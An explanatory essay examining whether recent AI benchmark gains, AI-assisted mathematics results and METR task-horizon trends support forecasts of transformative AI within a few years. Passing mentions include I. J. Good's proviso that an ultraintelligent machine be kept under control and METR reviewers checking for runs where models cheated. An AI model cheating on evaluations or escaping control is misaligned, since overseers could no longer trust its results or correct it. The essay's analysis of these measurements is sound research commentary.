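# Does rapid recent AI progress support forecasts of transformative AI soon?

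## The argument from recent progress and its premises

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Some researchers and forecasters expect it within a few years, usually on the grounds that AI systems have improved very fast and have begun to help build their successors.

Most people meet this argument through before-and-after examples. 80,000 Hours' *AI is now building AI twice as fast* (2026), a podcast script from a charity best known for its career advice, has a typical set. Late in 2023 Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, could not process a photograph or search the internet. Two years later Anthropic said that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build a whole workplace chat application in that time. A year after that, AI helped settle an 87-year-old mathematical problem. The script then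 describes a feedback loop in which each better model does more of the coding and experiments behind the next one, which therefore arrives sooner. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, estimates that Anthropic now improves its AI about twice as fast as it did a year ago.

Examples like these persuade quickly because they run several claims together. A feat in mathematics is evidence about mathematics, and it takes further steps to get from there to robots, or offices, or a date. Pulled apart, the argument has six premises:

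1. Measured capability has risen fast.
2. The measures reflect real ability, so that a system with high test scores can do the corresponding work.
3. The gains reach physical work as well as work at a screen.
4. The trend will continue for as long as the forecast needs it to.
5. AI will speed up the making of its successors.
6. Systems that capable would soon transform the economy.

The conclusion is that transformative AI will arrive in the near term, meaning within about five years. Some forecasts are much shorter. 80,000 Hours cites two safety researchers who changed their forecasts after METR's finding. Ryan Greenblatt calls it a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years, and Buck Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. Evidence for large change within five years can still give little support to these shorter forecasts.

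### What would count as transformative

Holden Karnofsky set out the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Besides the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives a longer definition that AI can meet in any of three ways. It could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive a transition comparable to those revolutions. It could do, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or for more than half of its wages. Or a technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself be the main driver of the transition.

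Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered the definition underestimated the scale of change it describes, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than anything the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars produced.

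A chart of that kind conveys the order of magnitude but doesn't show exactly which changes would qualify. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that even with Karnofsky's examples, it is far from obvious what would count as a change "comparable to" the industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra, who later worked on the question at Open Philanthropy, gave a more measurable threshold of economic growth ten times faster in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. If the world economy now grows by about 3% a year, that would mean growth of about 30% a year, enough to double the economy in under three years.

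Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, whereas the related terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence describe what a system can do. The discussion forum LessWrong opens its reference page *Transformative AI* with this distinction. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest.

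A system can meet one definition but not another. An AI might read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments so well that technology advances as it did in the Industrial Revolution, yet be unable to manage a shop or negotiate a lease. It would be transformative but not AGI. Karnofsky chose the broader term, "transformative AI", partly to include such cases. An AI that could do any office job, but cost several times a human worker's salary, would be AGI but might not change much.

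The difference became a public quarrel in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to the "AGI era". *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) pointed out that Brockman's phrase is a claim about how history may look back on the moment, and OpenAI did not formally declare that it had built AGI. An opinion piece in Entrepreneur, *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, contrasted Huang's claim with the business professor Ethan Mollick's view that current systems are "jagged", meaning superhuman in some narrow domains and unreliable in others. There is no agreed test for AGI, so a forecast of "AGI by 2028" means little unless we know what the forecaster would count as AGI.

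### Which premises the conclusion needs

The conclusion requires premises 1, 2 and 6, and either 4 or 5. How much it depends on premise 3 varies with how AI is supposed to change the world.

Rising test scores support a forecast only if they reflect ability that carries over outside the test. If they don't, nobody knows how far current systems are from transformative ones, and any extrapolation starts from a wrong estimate of what they can do now.

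The argument then requires further progress, and a continuing trend (premise 4) and an AI workforce (premise 5) can partly substitute for each other. Suppose, for illustration, that systems able to transform the economy are eight years away at the present pace, which puts them outside the five-year window. If AI doubles the pace of its own improvement, they arrive in four years. If a shortage of money or chips also halves the pace, they arrive in eight years, instead of the sixteen it would take without AI's help.

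Using AI to do AI research would not remedy every slowdown in progress. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, a primer written openly as advocacy, argues against the simplest version of the feedback loop. AI help speeds up the research work but supplies no extra chips or data, and every experiment still draws on the same limited computing power. Linch remarks that the atomic bomb would not have come in half the time if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast. Automated researchers therefore look like a remedy if progress slows because good ideas have become scarce, but much less of one if it slows because chip factories and power stations take years to build.

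Premise 6 has no such substitute. If AI progress takes the same eight years, and firms, hospitals and governments then need fifteen more to reorganise around the new systems, doubling the pace of AI progress shortens the total only from twenty-three years to nineteen. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, and a very capable system has few effects if few people use it. Very capable systems may speed up their own adoption, or have their effects through science without being widely used in ordinary offices. But these are arguments for premise 6, and they need their own evidence.

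Physical work matters most on Karnofsky's route through ordinary jobs, since so much paid labour consists of moving, building and looking after things. The route through science can begin with work on a computer, but people or machines must still run the experiments and manufacture what the research discovers, so weak robots would slow this route but not block it.

### How developers build and test these systems

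The evidence for all six premises uses a few technical terms. A *model* is the core of an AI system. It is a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. *Training* sets these numbers. A computer feeds a neural network many examples and adjusts the numbers slightly after each, so that the right output becomes more likely next time. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the example of a network that learns from a million labelled pictures to tell dogs from cats. The language models behind today's chatbots train mostly on text, and their task at first is to predict what comes next.

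*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, so forecasters often multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get *effective compute*.

After the first stage, developers commonly add *reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks*. The model attempts a task many times, a program checks each result, and training makes the successful attempts more likely in future. This works best where checking is quick and automatic, as it is for code with tests or a formal proof, but not for a business plan. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) likewise limits the claim in its title to software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to verify. This limit matters for premise 2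 because tasks that a program can check are also the easiest to put in a test.

An *agent* is a model that works in a loop: it takes a step, such as running a command or opening a web page, reads the result and chooses the next step, until it finishes or quits. The software that makes this possible is the *harness*. Entrepreneur describes it as the infrastructure that assembles the model's instructions, gives it access to tools, manages its memory and recovers from errors. The same model can score very differently in two harnesses, so a score measures the model and harness together.

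A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It reaches *saturation* when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so a better model could beat it by at most 2.4 percentage points.

### Where the argument comes from

The loop in premise 5 dates back to at least 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good described it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and said the first such machine would be the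 last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first step follows from Good's definition. The explosion also requires each improvement to make the next one easier to find, or at least not much harder. If the difficulty grows faster than the designer's ability, improvement slows. Present-day versions of the argument start with less capable systems than Good's, ones that help people do parts of AI research but are far from surpassing everyone at everything. Good also thought it more likely than not that the machine he defined would exist "within the twentieth century" (*All quotes from Irving John Good's*, organism.earth).

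Premises 1 and 4 come from a different practice, predicting dates by extrapolating a curve. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this early and repeatedly. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he estimated that computers fell short of intelligent nervous systems by a factor of one million, argued that the gap could close in ten years, and expected human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

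Twenty years later, Moravec used a more careful method in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started from the retina, whose function engineers understood fairly well. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 100 trillion instructions per second. Moravec concluded from the falling price of computing that cheap machines would reach that speed in the 2020s.

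In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec described how his forecast dates had changed. The earliest assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, which never came. His estimate of the brain's power also rose from one trillion to a hundred trillion operations per second. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, rejected the focus on hardware. He thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field still needed ideas, to the extent of "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Ray Kurzweil later popularised the same style of extrapolation, giving 2029 as his date for human-level AI. Karnofsky reviewed such work in 2016 and found little to go on, because the date when hardware would match the brain had very limited relevance to what AI would be able to do with it.

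Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020 tried to fill that gap by forecasting the cost of training. As Karnofsky explains it, the method estimates how much computation it would take to train a model about ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest tasks people do, some of which need days or months for a single attempt. At the time, this would have cost roughly a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. The report then projected how fast cheaper computing and better algorithms would reduce the cost, and how fast budgets would grow, to find when someone could afford the training. Cotra did this for several estimates of the computation required, one of them as large as all the computation done by animal brains over evolutionary history, and averaged the results. The probability of transformative AI came out at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and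 about 80% by 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her figures to 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, partly because the field had moved surprisingly fast.

The method assumes that computing power is the bottleneck, and that whoever can pay for the training will probably get a transformative system. Karnofsky listed ways this might fail, such as nobody finding a way to give an AI millions of attempts at something like running a research programme. Evidence up to 2026 supports the assumption better than it supports the forecast dates. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, credits Cotra with foreseeing that progress would come from ever more computing power, and finds that her estimates of spending and chip prices were close.

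The error lay in algorithmic progress. She had assumed gains of roughly 30% a year, and later measurements by the research group Epoch AI came out nearer 200%. With some smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute grew about 10.7 times a year, where the forecast had it growing 3.6 times. A simple formula shows what that does to a date:

years to wait = log(compute required ÷ compute available) ÷ log(growth per year)

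A gap of twelve orders of magnitude, the rough size Astral Codex Ten mentions, would take about 22 years to close at the slower rate and under 12 at the faster. Cotra's own dates do not follow directly from this calculation, because she averaged over many possible requirements. But when John Crox put Epoch's numbers into a later version of the model, which Tom Davidson had extended to account for AI's help with research, the date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Cotra wrote in the original report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the other three main inputs.

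## How fast benchmark scores have risen

Benchmark scores are the usual measure of what developers get from computing power and better algorithms, and they are the evidence people cite most often for premise 1. Four benchmarks launched since the start of 2025 test different skills: visual puzzles, unfamiliar games, research mathematics and expert knowledge. The best models of the day scored under 10% on all four at or near launch. The best scores on the first three have since passed 90%.

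### Four benchmarks from launch to the latest scores

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People had solved every task in trials, but AI systems did badly at first. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* gives 9.9% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and roughly 16% for xAI's Grok 4. According to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, GPT-5.6 scored above 90% by the summer of 2026, less than a year and a half after the benchmark's release.

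Much smaller efforts have since caught up. ARC Prize also runs a yearly competition on a private set of ARC-AGI-2 tasks. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026, when four teams passed 85%. The winning system used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to the winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

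ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and replaced the grids with turn-based games that come without instructions. Players must work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. About 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch, and people can solve all of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% three months later. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the second harness.

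ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that the foundation was wrong to expect AI to need far more moves than people even in games the AI won. With the more favourable harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels. It kept notes in a compact shorthand that it invented as it played, recording where objects were and the order in which actions had to be taken.

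Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI. Mathematicians wrote the problems at the level of their own research, and each has a definite answer that a program can check. A specialist may need weeks to solve one. The best score at the launch in July 2025 was about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98%.

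Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025, tests knowledge more than reasoning. It has about 2,500 short questions from specialists in over a hundred subjects, from the translation of ancient inscriptions to the anatomy of hummingbirds. No individual could do well on all of it, so there is no simple human score for comparison. At launch, leading models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly. By November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 37.5% without tools, which is also a fast rise, though slower than the one on the ARC puzzles.

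### Joining many tests into one index

A single benchmark is informative only for the short period between the first scores above zero and saturation. To track progress over several years, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the index includes 37 benchmarks.

The method resembles the one that examination boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has one number for its ability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which measures how sharply scores rise as ability passes the difficulty. An S-shaped logistic curve links the three:

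expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the recorded scores. Not every model has to take every test, but enough models must take more than one to link the old benchmarks to the new ones.

On an invented benchmark with difficulty 140 and slope 0.1, a model with ability 130 should score about 27%, one with ability 145 about 62%, one with ability 160 about 88%, and one with ability 175 about 97%. The same 15-point gain in ability raises the score by 35 percentage points in the middle of the curve and by 9 near the top. On a harder benchmark with difficulty 170 and the same slope, an increase in ability from 160 to 175 would raise the score from 27% to 62%. The index can therefore keep rising after scores on older tests have leveled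 off.

Epoch sets the scale's zero and unit by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The zero is arbitrary because only the difference between C and D enters the formula, so adding 1,000 to every ability and difficulty changes no predicted score. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged, so the unit is arbitrary too. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130, just as a day at 23°C is not 15% hotter than one at 20°C.

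At fifteen points a year, the best models improve each year by about three quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. On a benchmark with slope 0.1, a fifteen-point gain multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 4.5. It doesn't directly measure how much more useful the models become.

To test whether the pace had changed, Epoch fitted the record-setting scores with two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, instead of a single line. With data up to December 2025, the break fell in April 2024, and scores rose about 90% faster after it, at roughly 15 points a year compared with 8 before. A later Epoch estimate, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year. So growth on this index sped up around April 2024 and then stayed roughly steady.

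The comparison of the two slopes is more reliable than the number of points, because the later line would still be 90% steeper if the index had a different zero or unit. But a different mix of benchmarks, or a curve other than the logistic one, could change the result. Todd's best guess is that the top of Epoch's index depends heavily on mathematics, while Anthropic's internal version has more coding and agent tasks, and the two can give different impressions of the same model. The evidence for faster growth since 2024 is therefore strongest for the skills that benchmarks have tested most, which are mostly mathematics, coding and reasoning puzzles.

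### What can make a score misleading

A model may have been trained on a benchmark's questions and answers, because developers train on much of the public internet and benchmarks often end up there. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in open-source software that a model must fix, and reported in February 2026 that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. It stopped treating the benchmark as a good measure of coding ability.

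Leaks of this kind explain little of the rise on the ARC benchmarks, because ARC Prize scores models on unpublished tasks. They are a greater concern for FrontierMath, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has had access to many of its problems, though Epoch withheld others. But Astra scored 97.6%, so it must have solved nearly all of the withheld problems too.

The benchmark itself may be flawed. In the same audit, OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had tests that reject correct repairs. A capable model that had never seen the original repairs would fail some of these problems despite solving them correctly, while a model that had memorized the originals might pass. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore partly reflect memorization.

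In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and judged that published research contradicts about 29% of the answers. The exam's makers later put the share closer to 18%. Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected version in June 2026, which cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43.

The FrontierMath correction makes the rise look larger than it was, since the 5% comes from the old set and the 97.6% from the new one. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and no model could have got any of them right, the launch score on the sound problems would have been about 9% instead of 5%, which still leaves nearly all of the rise. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter, TheZvi, in November 2026 that Epoch had begun to publish reviews of benchmarks and had found severe issues in some common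 ones, so other score histories may need larger corrections.

The harness can matter more than either of these. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in two ways. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and between moves a model keeps only the notes that it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares this to a person remembering what they have just tried. ARC Prize published results for six settings of how long the model reasons:

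| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter, which lets Astra keep its train of thought, helped the model far more on this test than extra reasoning did. Astra scored 34 points higher at its lowest reasoning setting with the adapter than at its highest setting without it. The adapter runs were also faster, and they cost less at every setting.

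The most widely repeated scores were 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and that the site's own first report had mistakenly compared them directly. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an eightfold rise between one OpenAI model and the next. The shared harness is fairer for comparing models, but Astra's 99.9% score with the adapter is closer to what a customer could get the system to do, because people who use Astra don't normally wipe its memory between steps.

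The selection of tasks is harder to correct for. Benchmark makers look for tasks that current models fail, which lowers the first scores. Humanity's Last Exam excluded candidate questions that leading models answered correctly. If a model could answer 30 of 100 questions from specialists, and those 30 were removed, it would score zero on the rest. A slightly different model would then score above zero without being any better. The early part of a benchmark's curve is therefore the least reliable. Comparisons between later models on a fixed set of tasks are much less affected, so Astra's lead over Sol is more reliable evidence than the rise from 0.43%.

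A similar bias affects which benchmarks people discuss after a model's release. Business Standard lists several on which Astra scored far below the maximum. It scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests the automation of workflows with many steps. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, it scored 72.6% to Sol's 65.7%, and it took about 40 minutes per task to Sol's 75. Someone who saw only Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score would think it had transformed the field, although its OSWorld score alone makes it look like an ordinary upgrade.

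ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but does not claim that it is AGI. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize said at the benchmark's launch that saturating it would not prove that AGI had arrived.

### After saturation: open problems in mathematics

Unsolved mathematical problems avoid several of these difficulties, because a model cannot have seen a solution in training and there is no answer key that could contain errors. In 2026 AI systems began to solve such problems, and the problems they solved became more important month by month.

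Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* dates the start to 20 May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points, among a given number in the plane, can be exactly one unit apart. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had reported progress on the same problem hours earlier, building on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started.

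On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, in which Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. They included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times (*AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*) that he had never expected to see it proved in his lifetime.

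Six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs. It is that every input at which the function equals zero has a real part of one half, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Mathematicians care because the positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes can differ from a simple estimate. Alpöge's argument also covers the generalised hypothesis for a related family, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not every wider version that mathematicians have proposed.

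#### Who has checked what

The best-supported results come with a proof in Lean, a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how mathematicians otherwise check and recheck proofs by hand, and how a tiny error can invalidate a proof that looked complete. OpenAI wrote its Navier–Stokes result in Lean, and Buckmaster held back one of his own results because its Lean check had not finished. Many of the October manuscripts also have Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that those without one might contain errors.

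The Riemann proof is the most thoroughly checked. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper, and a day later the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the result. According to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, they checked whether the problem was stated correctly, the code ran, the theorem proved was the one claimed, and the proof was valid.

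A theorem's wording deserves as much care as its proof, since a program can correctly prove a theorem that someone has weakened without saying so. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib more than a year and a half before the proof, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches Mathlib's version.

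Several checking programs, some from outside the Lean project, then accepted the proof, so a fault in one alone would not let an error through. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of the checks. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the log shows that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes that a few more checks were still running on 22 November, including a second pass over the whole exported proof by Lean's own checker.

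The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved that day. Its prize rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute has not decided whether to award the prize.

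The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that nobody yet fully understands the proof. In *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026), Brian Conrad criticises Alpöge for releasing a proof he did not fully understand. Conrad once supervised Alessandro Masullo, who announced his own incomplete proof on the same day, after nearly twelve years of work without AI. According to TheZvi, Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, which should make it easier to study.

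#### How much this says about AI

The result was joint work by a mathematician, Levent Alpöge, and a model, Claude. Alpöge says that he brought together two ideas in a simplified setting and chose the direction, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. The work took about six weeks, according to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and used a version of Claude that Anthropic had not released, so a member of the public with a subscription could not expect to repeat it. It also started from very recent work. According to TheZvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the timeline in Alpöge's note begins with OpenAI's announcement of 6 October.

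Selection could still make the October release misleading. Mathematics has thousands of open problems, and if a company tries its model on a great many of them and publishes the successes, a list of hundreds can mean either that the model is good at everything or that those problems happen to suit it. This objection is much weaker for the Riemann hypothesis, which people had named for years in advance as the sort of result that would mark very advanced AI.

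AI's mathematical ability rose faster than informed people expected, even those who had followed the previous six months of progress. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. A week before the announcement, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 2035. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had suggested 2050 about five weeks earlier.

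Eliezer Yudkowsky and Understanding AI disagree about how far the lesson extends. Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Understanding AI thinks he may be right, but takes seriously the possibility that this kind of intelligence does not reach far beyond mathematics and code, so that a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding. A computer can check every step of a formal proof and show the model where it went wrong, but a model planning a wedding can't get that kind of feedback from the guests.

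## The length of tasks that AI systems can complete

A score on a mathematics benchmark is hard to relate to the work people do. METR instead measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

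METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure to help explain why AI was improving very fast on tests yet could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant. Agents seemed to have most of the knowledge needed for single steps but often failed to string many steps together. If so, the length of a task should predict whether an agent completes it, and METR found that it was a strong predictor.

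METR's horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long the model can run by itself. Anthropic was describing running time when it said that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would, partly because they often write a program in one go.

### How METR measures a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a method that starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task must be self-contained, have a clear goal that a program can check, and be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes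 a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

METR then pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

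Next come the AI attempts. METR chooses a harness for the model on a small separate set of tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's success to the logarithm of the human time:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. Epoch uses the same S-shaped curve for its capabilities index, but with an inferred difficulty instead of human time. Because the curve uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two is the same step as going from ten to twenty.

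The 80% horizon is the task length at which the formula gives an 80% chance of success. To reach it, h must be halved 1.39 ÷ β times, so a flat curve puts the two horizons far apart. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. (Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon at 4 hours.) Going from 16 hours to 3 takes about 2.4 halvings, which gives a β of 0.57. With that slope, the curve predicts success on 91% of one-hour tasks, 80% of three-hour tasks and 32% of forty-hour tasks. If the curve were twice as steep, the 80% horizon would be about 7 hours.

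The same curve would put the model's 99% horizon at just under four minutes. That estimate is not very reliable, and METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could invalidate the result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

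A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR found that GPT-5, which has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long and always failed on another third. Its results varied from run to run only on the rest. Asking such a model to retry a two-hour task it has failed may therefore not help.

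### From seconds to a working week

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the horizons of several models. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could do tasks that took a programmer about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached about 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

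These figures come from more than one version of the test. In January, METR (2026) replaced its original set of tasks with Time Horizon 1.1, or TH1.1. The number of tasks rose from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also dropped or rewrote tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. It retested 14 models, including these five:

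| Model | Horizon on the original tasks (minutes) | Horizon on TH1.1 (minutes) | Confidence interval on TH1.1 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

METR's estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend line became steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. Over the whole period from 2019 it stayed at 196 days, although METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models.

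METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The choice of tasks is therefore one reason people quote different doubling times, but the choice of starting year makes a larger difference. Starting in 2019 gives a doubling time more than twice as long as starting in 2024.

METR also changed its testing software at the same time. Harnesses had a large effect on ARC-AGI-3 results, but this change had only a small effect. On the new tasks, o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

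In March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a part of curve fitting that discourages extreme values. The correction lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. By May the best models could complete most of METR's tasks. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview that month, it warned that the tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

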